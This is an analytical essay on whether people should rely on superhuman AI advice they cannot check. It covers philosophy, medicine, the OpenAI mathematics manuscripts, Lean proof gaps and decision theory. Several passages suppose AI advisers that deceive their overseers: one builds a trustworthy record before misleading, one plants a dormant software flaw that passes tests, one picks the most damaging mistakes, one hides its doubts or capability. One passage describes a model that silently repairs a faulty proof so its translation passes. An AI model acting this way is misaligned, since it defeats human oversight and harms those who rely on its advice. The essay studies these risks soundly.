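# Distrusting all superhuman AI advice that people cannot check: the case and the costs

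## The rule and the argument behind it

AI systems may come to give advice that is better than any human expert's but that no human expert can check. One proposal is not to rely on such advice at all. The most familiar version is a warning against letting AI systems settle philosophical questions, but the reasons people give for it seem to apply to medicine, strategy, science and government as well.

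A hypothetical health ministry has used an AI system for several years, and the system's forecasts have beaten those of every panel of epidemiologists the ministry has compared it with. The ministry now asks how to slow the spread of antibiotic resistance over the next thirty years, and the system recommends withdrawing two common antibiotics from family doctors at once. Some patients will do worse this winter as a result, and the benefit is decades away. The reasoning involves so many interactions between bacterial strains, prescribing habits and travel that no team of experts can follow it. The experts who try reach different opinions, and the ministry has to decide this year.

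The recommendation is *superhuman advice*, meaning a judgment or recommendation from an AI that is more capable than any human on the question asked. It is also *uncheckable advice*, because people have no way to establish whether it is correct before they must act on it. The ministry may well know in thirty years whether the system was right, but the advice is still uncheckable because the ministry must decide now. *Verification* means any procedure that lets people establish whether an answer is right without taking the adviser's word. *Deference* means adopting an adviser's judgment because of who gave it, without assessing the reasons. A ministry that withdraws the drugs because the system has an excellent record is deferring.

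The *blanket rule* is the policy of never relying on superhuman advice that people cannot check, whatever its subject. A ministry that follows the rule goes by its own experts, as if it had never received the AI system's advice. If that advice was correct, the lives it would have saved are *value forgone*, the benefit people lose when they refuse or delay correct advice because they cannot check it.

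### The argument about philosophy

The narrow argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Philosophical answers have no agreed test.
2. The AI could be wrong, or could mislead the people who ask it.
3. If it did either, people could not tell.
4. People should not rely on an answer if they could not tell that it was wrong.
5. So people should not rely on the AI's answer.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a long-standing writer on AI safety, has given the first premise its most concrete defence. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared philosophy with drawing human hands, which image generators of the time did badly. Both tasks suffer from a shortage of good training examples, but developers can photograph more hands, the anatomy is well understood, and anyone can see when a picture has six fingers. Philosophy has no quick way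 to produce more good examples, no explicit understanding of the principles involved, and no easy way to recognise progress. Dai later added a comment that AI-drawn hands had become a lot better. This fits his account, since everybody can spot the failures, but it does not show that AI will stay bad at philosophy.

The second premise conflates two failures that need separate treatment. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes capability (whether the AI can do philosophy of a kind that humans would endorse on reflection) from disposition (whether it will). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, and he worries mostly about the disposition. A *faithful adviser* is competent on the question and tries to give the answer that serves the person asking.

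Making an AI both aligned and philosophically competent may be harder than making it either one. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* starts from the fact that philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent reasoner ought to be unsure. Some possibilities imply that serving humans is sometimes wrong, for example if there is an objective morality that humans often get wrong. Training an AI to be wholly committed to human wishes therefore discourages a line of thought that good philosophy requires. The AI might settle on whichever theory of ethics conflicts least with that commitment, or it might hide its doubts. One reader replied that developers could use one system for philosophical research and another, with no philosophical ambitions, to carry out instructions. That might work, but people would still have to take the research system's answers on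 trust.

Feeling convinced by an AI's explanation is a poor test of its advice when the AI is much better at arguing than its audience, so the AI's ability to explain itself is a weak objection to the third premise. Dai fears that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion and that people will have no defence against persuasive but bad philosophical arguments. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of his brief notes, he suggests that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Judging by neighbouring fields such as metaethics, he thinks this could take at least several decades.

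The fourth premise carries the weight, and it is the one that people are least likely to notice they have accepted.

### Why the argument does not stop at philosophy

Only the first premise mentions philosophy, and it serves only to support the third. Anything else that leaves people unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one would support the third premise equally well. For the ministry, the first premise becomes "nobody can test this recommendation before the decision falls due", and the rest of the argument works unchanged. The same substitution works for a general who must choose a deterrence strategy against an enemy who may never attack, or for a patient with a disease too rare for a trial. Somebody who accepts the argument for ethics but defers to the AI about antibiotics has to explain why the two cases differ.

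A commenter asked Dai why anyone should worry about philosophy in particular, when an AI might equally produce economic policies that look good but are bad. On this view, philosophy is one instance of a general problem, because developers who train an AI on human approval reward it for answers that seem right to humans. Dai replied that humanity can probably recover from bad economic policies, so they are not much of a threat to its survival.

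Dai's reply is sensible, but it changes the subject from checkability to reversibility, and the questions where mistakes are irreversible are not the same as the philosophical ones. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on. His examples range from whether a hot dog is a sandwich, to everyday judgments about honesty, to whether a fetus is a person. He also thinks that wrong answers to some policy questions, such as what the early rules should be for settling space or for governing a world with advanced AI, could do permanent damage if they became locked in. A rule based on Dai's reply would require people to distrust uncheckable advice wherever a mistake would be permanent, which would allow them to trust such advice on much of philosophy but not on some economic questions.

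Carlsmith offers a better candidate for the missing difference. He says that in many fields people can't check a claim when they have to decide, but most of these fields allow indirect checks. In 2025, people couldn't grade a forecast about 2027, but they could grade the same forecaster's older or shorter-range forecasts. Testing whether a powerful new AI system will turn on its makers isn't safe, but people can examine how similar safety arguments fared for weaker systems. Philosophy, and ethics above all, never provides that kind of feedback. Philosophers do sometimes reach a consensus, but that doesn't settle whether they are right.

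This difference is real, and it favours the health ministry, whose system has years of graded forecasts behind it. But the ministry still cannot check the antibiotic recommendation itself. Its evidence is about the adviser, and to act on that evidence is to defer, which the fourth premise rules out. So anyone who draws the line where Carlsmith's observation suggests has given up the fourth premise and now holds something like "rely on an uncheckable answer only where the adviser has a record on similar questions". That may be a much better principle, but it is not the one originally used to condemn AI philosophy.

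Philosophy might also be set apart on the ground that ethics may have no correct answers that all rational beings would reach. Carlsmith suspects this, and suspects that people want an AI to extend their own particular ways of thinking, which they understand poorly. A mistake would then be a departure from what humans would endorse after reflection, and an AI with alien good sense could still make one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues the reverse in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). If moral truth consists in facts about human attitudes, an AI should find it easier to discover, because one can in principle verify what people would care about under given conditions. Both arguments concern how hard ethics is, and neither gives people a way to check the antibiotic advice.

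### Three strengths of distrust

"Do not rely on it" can mean at least three things, which are easier to distinguish with some invented numbers. Suppose the ministry's own experts put the chance that withdrawal is the better policy at 30 per cent, and that, going by its record, the system picks the better of two options nine times in ten. If the system recommends withdrawal, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises that chance to about 79 per cent.

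The mildest policy is *discounting*, which means giving advice less weight than the adviser's apparent ability would warrant. If the ministry treats the system as right only six times in ten, its estimate rises to about 39 per cent. That is too low to change the decision if the ministry picks whichever policy it thinks is more likely to be better. In this illustration, the advice would change the decision only if the ministry treated the system as right more than seven times in ten. Discounting therefore falls short of the blanket rule, strictly understood, because discounted advice can still change a close decision.

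A stricter policy is not to act on the advice. Officials may privately raise their confidence from 30 to 79 per cent, but they must decide as they would have at 30. Similarly, a judge who has seen inadmissible evidence must set it aside, even though the judge may feel sure of the defendant's guilt. The judge accepts some wrong verdicts in exchange for a procedure that is safer over many trials. Whether a similar trade-off is worthwhile with AI advice depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm the errors do.

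The strictest option is *refusal*, which lets the advice have no effect on belief. It is the limit of discounting, where the advice gets zero weight, so the estimate stays at 30 per cent, as if the system had tossed a coin. Refusal makes sense if people think the adviser's record is no evidence about this answer, perhaps because a system that meant to mislead them would first have built up the same record. But refusal is hard in practice, because few officials could read a recommendation from the best forecaster they have ever known without changing their beliefs at all.

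All three policies leave people free to treat the advice as a suggestion to test. Suppose the system's case for withdrawal includes the claim that bacteria resistant to one of the two drugs also tend to resist a third, which hospitals keep in reserve. A laboratory can test that in weeks. If the claim holds up, the ministry may use it, since it is now relying on the laboratory. Even under refusal, a superhuman adviser might keep much of its value this way, because in many fields the hard part is finding the right idea.

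But people can test only a few claims, and an adviser that chooses which ones has some control over what they conclude, even if every suggestion it makes turns out to be true. Carlsmith describes a related problem, in which an AI may be able to predict that people will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI presents it. A ministry that wanted to keep out even this influence would have to draw up its own list of claims to test, and would lose much of the benefit of asking the AI.

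### Where people stand

The adviser in the ministry's case is hypothetical, and a superhuman philosopher is even further off. In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog judged that current AI models answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students. This is one writer's impression, but the comparison matters because AI may be improving at a different speed in other fields. In June 2026 the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai, partly about whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must lag dangerously behind their raw ability in coding, mathematics and science.

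Dai has worried about this for years. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he wrote that almost nobody else was working on making AI systems philosophically competent, and he described the views of four people he had talked to. One expected an early, well-behaved AI to make digital copies of human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea and felt fairly sure it would work. The other two took the problem seriously but worked mostly on other things. Replying to Carlsmith's essay in 2026, Dai explained how the lag could lead to disaster. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and human judges are vulnerable to a system that optimises hard for their approval. Dai is also underwhelmed by the public results of *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, often with help from other AI systems. People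 might then discover, too late to stop, that their machines surpass them at nearly everything except philosophy.

Dai's concern differs somewhat from the one in the numbered argument. If AI systems lag in philosophy, their philosophical advice is not superhuman. The danger is that nobody would notice, since a system with a superhuman record in science and a mediocre grasp of ethics could look from outside just like a superhuman philosopher. The commenter who brought up economic policies under Dai's earlier post also objected that people would notice, and would no more give power to an AI that was bad at philosophy than hire one that was bad at mathematics as a mathematician. But people find out that an AI is bad at mathematics by checking its proofs. For the wider rule, Dai's concern is mainly a reason not to trust an adviser in one field because of its reputation in another.

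Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic. He doubts that people can make a much smarter system safe by inspecting what it produces, whatever the subject.

People at the other end of the debate expect AI judgment to be better than human judgment even where nobody can check it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if AI systems missed, they would probably come closer than humans. He mainly argues against the fourth premise. He says people know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false traces of a past. He also argues that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they gained some philosophical ability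 along with general intelligence, so developers who aim directly at clear thinking should do at least as well. Under his own name, Matthew Adelstein, he told Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a very good future.

The analogy shows that an answer can be known even if it cannot be checked, but it is much less helpful to a person who has to choose an adviser. Humans who trust their own belief in an old universe are not choosing between two strangers, one of whom may be lying. The ministry is closer to that position, and so is anyone who asks two superhuman systems the same moral question and gets two fluent, incompatible replies. Adelstein proposes several ways to tell which systems deserve trust. One is to have AI systems grade their successors, but his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this would work as well as it needs to.

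## Sorting advice by whether and how it can be checked

People who can check an answer don't need to decide whether to trust the system that gave it. The blanket rule therefore applies only to advice that people still can't check after trying every available method, and what they lose by following the rule depends on how much of that advice there is. To sort advice by whether and how people can check it, we can ask five questions.

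1. Can people redo the work? An auditor can recalculate a company's accounts from the same receipts. This helps with superhuman advice only if the AI's advantage is mostly speed or patience, since people who lack the ability to produce an answer cannot produce it a second time.
2. Can they check a certificate, meaning something supplied with the answer that makes it easy to confirm? If an AI names two numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them, even if nobody could have found them.
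3. Can they test the advice cheaply at small scale? A farmer can plant one field with a recommended seed before planting the other forty.
4. Can they wait for the outcome? A forecast of tomorrow's weather needs only a day.
5. Can they do none of these before they have to act? Then the advice is uncheckable.

One recommendation often contains claims that differ in whether or how they can be checked. The health ministry could stop family doctors in a single province from prescribing the two antibiotics, and after one winter it would know how many patients did worse. But the ministry would learn almost nothing about resistance in thirty years, which is the reason for withdrawing the drugs.

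### Deadlines and budgets

A check is only useful if it finishes before the decision and costs less than the decision is worth. Advice that takes three years to check is checkable for a ministry that has five years to decide, but not for one that has a single year. Similarly, a small charity may have to treat a claim as uncheckable because it cannot afford the trial that would settle it, even if a large drug company could.

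People can sometimes postpone the deadline, but if the advice was right, they lose more the longer they wait. The blanket rule therefore delays the use of advice that can eventually be confirmed and permanently prevents the use of advice that can't.

Checks also vary in how many mistakes they catch. Suppose 20 of an adviser's 100 answers are wrong, and a check catches 16 of them and never rejects a right answer. Then 84 answers pass, and 4 of those, just under 5 per cent, are wrong. That error rate may be good enough for a restaurant's booking software, but it is far too high for a nuclear reactor. This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are accidental. If the adviser is trying to mislead people and can predict which mistakes the check would catch, the check may catch none of the 20, and the error rate stays at 20 per cent.

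### Six examples

The table sorts six pieces of advice that a superhuman adviser might give, and the times are rough. The last example comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The adviser might claim, for instance, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people.

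| Advice | Best check before acting | Time needed | What the check leaves open | What the blanket rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Certificate: a computer confirms every step | Minutes to days | Whether the formal statement says what people meant | Nothing: people may use it |
| A change to a company's payment software | Reading the code, then trying it on a few customers | Hours to weeks | Rare failures and deliberately hidden flaws | Little, if the tests are good |
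| A drug candidate | Laboratory work, then clinical trials | Years | Rare or late side effects | Waiting for the trials |
| A ten-year economic forecast | Waiting | Ten years | Nearly everything, if the policy is due this year | Ignoring it |
| A military strategy | War games and exercises | Weeks to months | How a real enemy will respond | Ignoring whatever the exercises cannot test |
| A claim in population ethics | Checking the logic of the argument | Days to months | Whether the premises are true | Ignoring it indefinitely |

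Waiting ten years may not be enough to check the forecast. If an AI predicts a recession unless the government cuts taxes, and the government cuts them and no recession follows, nobody has seen what would have happened without the cuts. Deterrence has the same problem, because a general whose enemy never attacks cannot tell whether the strategy worked or the enemy never meant to attack.

The drug is in the middle of the table because whether the AI's advice about it can be checked depends on how long the person asking can wait. A company with a ten-year research plan can wait for the trials, but a patient with six months to live cannot. Under the blanket rule, that patient must go without the drug even if the AI is right about it.

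### The OpenAI manuscripts

Superhuman work should be easiest to check in mathematics, but a recent case shows how much checking remains even there. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026, produced by an AI model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can confirm each step.

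Of the 719 OpenAI manuscripts that remained after the first withdrawals, 419 had no certificate for their main result. The other 300, or about 42 per cent, had a main result formalised in Lean. These figures rest on OpenAI's own count, as given in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results may be faulty.

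OpenAI had held itself to a stricter standard two months earlier. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covered only ten results, and the company formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of them and concentrate on the formal statements and the definitions they use.

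Without a certificate, somebody has to read the proof. OpenAI attempted ten specialist research problems in February and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. If, for illustration, each of the 419 manuscripts took a specialist two weeks, one person would need about sixteen years to read them all. The model needed far less time. Most results followed one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

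Some of the papers may also be too hard for a patient reader to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems, Infobae reports. Outsiders cannot rerun the work either. The model is unreleased and OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts.

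Errors turned up within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair a proof and others to clarify the conditions under which a result holds, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae, citing Scientific American, says that outside experts spotted the wrong sign, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. An internal discovery would be weaker evidence that outsiders can check such work, since OpenAI has the model and far more computing power.

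Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but that counts only the fatal errors people found in a day, and most of the manuscripts had hardly any readers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack Lean verification.

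Sutherland's estimate seems a fair summary of the state of the unformalised papers. People can check them in principle, but slowly and at great expense, so they are uncheckable only for the few people who need to rely on one soon. A mathematician can leave a doubtful theorem alone for five years and lose little, which is why the blanket rule does much less harm in pure mathematics than in medicine.

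### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose an author wants a theorem about a kind of fluid flow but mistakenly writes down conditions that no flow could satisfy. Every conclusion about such flows is then trivially true, and Lean accepts the proof even though the theorem applies to no flow. A person who knows the subject has to catch this by reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

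There can also be a gap between the formal proof and the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated it first on a small example. They took the true claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, and they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of it to translate into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although p(0) is 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. So the original argument was wrong, and its "translation" passed. The reason is that a system judged only on whether its Lean code compiles has every incentive to repair or replace a bad argument.

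The three mathematicians then turned to OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem announced in September 2026. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's answer was that solutions can break down in finite time, and it published both a paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest step in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. For another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method.

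Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Somebody who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger step in another problem has no certificate for it. Likewise, a government that received a certified policy recommendation and then applied the AI's written reasoning to a second policy would have no certificate for that reasoning.

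A certificate also doesn't help people who are not allowed to see the work. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in the strict sense mathematicians require. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, Hindustan Times reports. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, the company's decision, rather than the difficulty of the mathematics, prevents everybody else from checking the result. A government that adopted the blanket rule could make somewhat more advice checkable just by demanding to see the working.

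### Whether judging is easier than producing

Mathematics could be a special case. In other fields, how much advice the blanket rule covers depends on which side is right in an old disagreement among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their makers intend.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the pessimistic position in MIRI's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 28 to 31 concern checking. An AI that is smarter than people in some field considers options they would not think of, so they cannot foresee everything it might do (28). Its outputs take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from inspecting an output whether the consequences will be good (29). An AI that can do something decisive that people cannot already do must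 be using knowledge they lack, so they cannot work out all the results of its plan (30). An AI that understands its situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them, including about how clever it is (31).

Point 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thinks no such act can be safe to use after human checking but unsafe without it. This claim is narrower than the claim that people can never check superhuman advice.

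Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, is more optimistic because he thinks judging work is usually easier than producing it. People depend on this whenever they buy something they could not have made. If it holds for research, AI systems could do much of the work of making AI safe, and people could judge the results.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that judging is as easy as this requires. He says that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his desk chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was making his life worse in some way he had not noticed. A badly placed screen gives its owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never connect the two. Buyers don't know to look for such defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expects research that people hand over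 to AI to have similar unnoticed defects, because people will not know what to pay attention to.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he had described the wrong claim. "Judging is easier than producing" compares two tasks, and both might be hard. A buyer can miss the defect in a chair and still find it far easier to choose a chair than to build one. This correction seems right, but Wentworth argued in the same discussion that he does not need most important properties to be hard to check. In his view, handing work over to an AI system is unsafe if people's survival depends on even one property of the system that they cannot check.

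The correction matters even more for the blanket rule, which depends on whether people can judge an answer before they must act. Comparing judging with producing does not settle that. OpenAI says that its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. On those figures, judging took about a fifth as long as producing, as Christiano would expect, but both tasks relied on machines. When people judge a machine's work, judging can easily take longer than producing. Human mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes argument seven weeks after its release.

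The intuition that judging is easy may come partly from puzzles that people selected because they are easy to judge. Sudoku, for example, belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution. Choosing the refrigerator that will best serve someone's long-term interests is not in NP, because nobody can write down the condition that the right refrigerator has to meet. Even if an AI supplied a flawless formal proof that one model is best, the shopper could not tell whether the proof's assumptions described her interests correctly. Lean leaves the same gap between a formal statement and what people meant, but the gap is far wider for refrigerators than for fluid flow.

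### The dispute applied to the six examples

Christiano is clearly right about the theorem. Lean checks only the proof the AI settled on, so people don't need to survey everything the AI considered, which Yudkowsky correctly says they cannot do. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a theorem does not save or destroy the world by itself.

For the software change, which side has the stronger case depends on the adviser's motives. Reviewers can spot ordinary bugs more easily than they can write the whole program, and a company that releases a change to 1 per cent of its customers can reverse it if payments start to fail. But an AI that wanted to plant a flaw could disguise it as ordinary code and keep it inactive until long after the trial. Yudkowsky's point about deception and Wentworth's point about unnoticed defects both apply to such an adviser, and passing the tests is then much weaker evidence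 that the change is safe.

Nobody can look at a new drug molecule and know what it will do in a human body, just as Yudkowsky says of AI outputs in general. Doctors instead give the drug to a few hundred people and watch what happens. In point 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out. They could, however, switch it on and feel the cold. Doing so would not show them that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer, which took modern scientists decades to work out. Similarly, a drug trial can establish a benefit without anybody understanding the mechanism, but it can miss a harm that is rare, appears late or occurs outside the trial.

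The drug is also a counterexample to Christiano's generalisation that judging is easier than producing, since trials usually take longer and cost more than finding the molecule. People run the trials anyway, and that matters more for the blanket rule than how hard the trials are.

An AI might write the economic forecast in a minute, but the government would have to wait ten years to see how accurate it was. Economists could find mistakes in the data or arithmetic sooner, but a superhuman forecaster is unlikely to make many of those, and economists cannot assess the claims that make its forecast better than their own.

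Yudkowsky's argument fits the military strategy best. A plan that wins by surprise relies on something the enemy has not thought of, and the general's own staff have probably not thought of it either. If the staff could foresee every consequence, they could probably have devised the plan themselves. A chess player can often appreciate a brilliant move he would never have found, but he can also admire a move that loses twenty turns later for reasons he does not understand. War games help, particularly if another AI system plays the enemy, but then the staff have to trust the second system to play as the enemy would.

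Christiano's claim holds for arguments in population ethics but not for their conclusions. Philosophers find it much easier to recognise a good counterexample than to invent one, and they could check that a conclusion follows from its premises, perhaps even in Lean. But if an AI told them that a premise was true and gave no further argument, they could judge it only by their own reactions. This is an especially clear case of Wentworth's single uncheckable property, because the truth of the premises is what people wanted to know.

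The blanket rule therefore burdens mathematicians very little and software companies not much more, while patients and drug companies mainly lose time. It applies fully to the forecast, much of the strategy, and the ethical claim. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that these cases include a disproportionate share of the most important decisions. There is good reason to believe him, because a country going to war can't test its plan on a small scale and try again if it fails, as people can when they test a seed on one field or software on a few customers.

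## Working out when ignoring an adviser is better than listening

People who cannot check a piece of advice before they must act can still work out whether following it is a good bet. Suppose the advice is good with probability *p*. If it is good, following it leaves them better off by *g* than they would have been without it, and if it is bad, following it leaves them worse off by *l*. Ignoring it changes nothing. Following the advice pays on average only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which rearranges to

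*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

When bad advice does as much harm as good advice does good, the break-even probability is 50 per cent. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the break-even probability rises to 99 per cent. It is low when the benefit is much larger than the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the two antibiotics would save 9,000 lives if the AI system is right and cause 1,000 deaths if it is wrong. The break-even probability is then 10 per cent, so the health ministry should withdraw the drugs even if it thinks the system is probably wrong, as long as it puts the chance that the system is right above that.

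The fourth premise of the argument about philosophy is that people should not rely on an answer if they could not tell that it was wrong. None of these quantities appears in that premise. Anyone who applies it to every subject must believe that *p* is always too low, or *l* always too high, for the advice to be worth following. That is a strong claim, because even when the harm from bad advice would be 99 times the benefit from good advice, advice that is 99.5 per cent likely to be good is worth following.

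However, *p* is easy to overestimate. Suppose the system answered 90 of its last 100 questions correctly. On 80 of the 100, it agreed with the ministry's experts and both were right, so its advice made no difference. On the other 20, it disagreed with them and was right 10 times. A ministry deciding whether to overrule its experts should estimate *p* from those 20 questions, on which the system was right 50 per cent of the time.

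The adviser's motives affect both *p* and *l*. Many of an honest adviser's mistakes do little damage, but a hostile adviser picks the mistake that does the most. If sabotage does fifty times the damage of an ordinary mistake, a 1 per cent chance of sabotage carries five times the expected damage of a 10 per cent chance of an ordinary mistake. So a ministry can't decide whether to follow the system's advice by counting how often it has been wrong.

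### Good's theorem

The break-even formula compares following advice with ignoring it, but people can also give the advice the weight it deserves and then choose. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, nobody should expect to do worse this way than by ignoring the advice. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

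The theorem is about a Bayesian, someone who gives every possibility a probability, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Neth illustrates the theorem in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so it is best not to bet. But horse A has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and horse B has the same chance if it is sunny. Someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the favourite and expect to make 25 cents.

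The general proof compares two sums. If *E* stands for the possible messages and *A* for the available actions, then

Σ P(*E*) × max EU(*A* given *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) × EU(*A* given *E*).

On the left, the listener picks the best action for each message, while on the right they must pick one action to take for every message. A listener who hears the message can still take that same action every time, so the left side is at least as large as the right. It is larger unless one action is best for every message.

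This is awkward for anyone who defends refusal, the policy of giving advice no weight. The theorem still applies when the adviser may be lying. In Neth's example of a stranger who offers tips at a racetrack, the listener learns only what the stranger says, not which horse is likely to win. The ministry likewise learns only that the system recommended withdrawal, and it can decide for itself how much that shows. If it knew that the system was always wrong about questions with two possible answers, it could do the opposite every time and never make a mistake, whereas advice that was right half the time on such questions would be useless.

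### What a defender of refusal must deny

The theorem applies only if the ministry knows how the system produces its messages, the ministry reasons without error, and the system does not adapt to the ministry's policy. Anyone who defends refusing the advice has to argue that at least one of these conditions fails.

A thermometer is useful because its owner knows how its readings depend on the temperature. To use the system in the same way, the ministry has to know how likely the system is to recommend withdrawal when withdrawal is better, and how likely it is to do so when withdrawal is not better. Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only as calculated with the listener's own probabilities. If the ministry believes that the system is right in nine out of ten disagreements with the ministry's experts, but it is right in only four, the ministry will expect to gain by listening and will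 lose on average.

A Bayesian would reply that a ministry unsure of the system's accuracy should give each possible accuracy a probability and take the average. The defender of refusal can answer that these probabilities would be made up, and that an honest ministry would admit to having only a range. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities.

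Suppose the ministry gains one unit if it chooses the better policy, loses one if it chooses the worse, and gets nothing if it postpones the decision. Its experts give withdrawal a 30 per cent chance of being better, so it keeps the drugs and expects to gain 0.4. Now suppose it first asks the system, whose accuracy could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Whichever policy the system recommends, the ministry can conclude only that the chance that withdrawal is better lies between 5 and 79 per cent. If it judges each option by the worst case, keeping the drugs now looks like a loss, so it postpones and gets nothing. The ministry could have predicted this result and would have done better not to ask.

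This defence of refusal is coherent, but it depends on judging options by their worst case. A ministry that always judged this way would also have trouble using human experts, because it knows only roughly how accurate they are.

The assumption of error-free reasoning is easier to deny. Neth imagines that Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss, she should become two-thirds confident that the second will match it. The small bet then gains 33 cents on average, while the large one loses $2. But Ann knows that she might overreact to the first toss and take the large bet. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she should refuse to look, although looking is free and the information is relevant. This holds even if Ann in fact reasons well, as long as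 she has good grounds to think she might make a mistake.

Neth suggests that, for the same reason, it can be rational to refuse to talk to a manipulative person, even one who says only true things. This fits superhuman advice well because a skilled persuader, unlike the coin in Ann's case, can find the true statements that people are most likely to misjudge. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that free evidence can be worth refusing even for people who update as Bayesians say they should, because some inquiries are biased.

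However, a ministry that worries about its own reasoning can take milder steps than refusing advice. It could ask for a one-word recommendation without an explanation, since an adviser has much less opportunity to sway its reasoning with one word than with a hundred pages. It could also decide how much weight to give the recommendation before hearing it, much as Ann could promise a friend that she will make only small bets. These precautions protect the ministry from its own mistakes, but not from a wrong recommendation.

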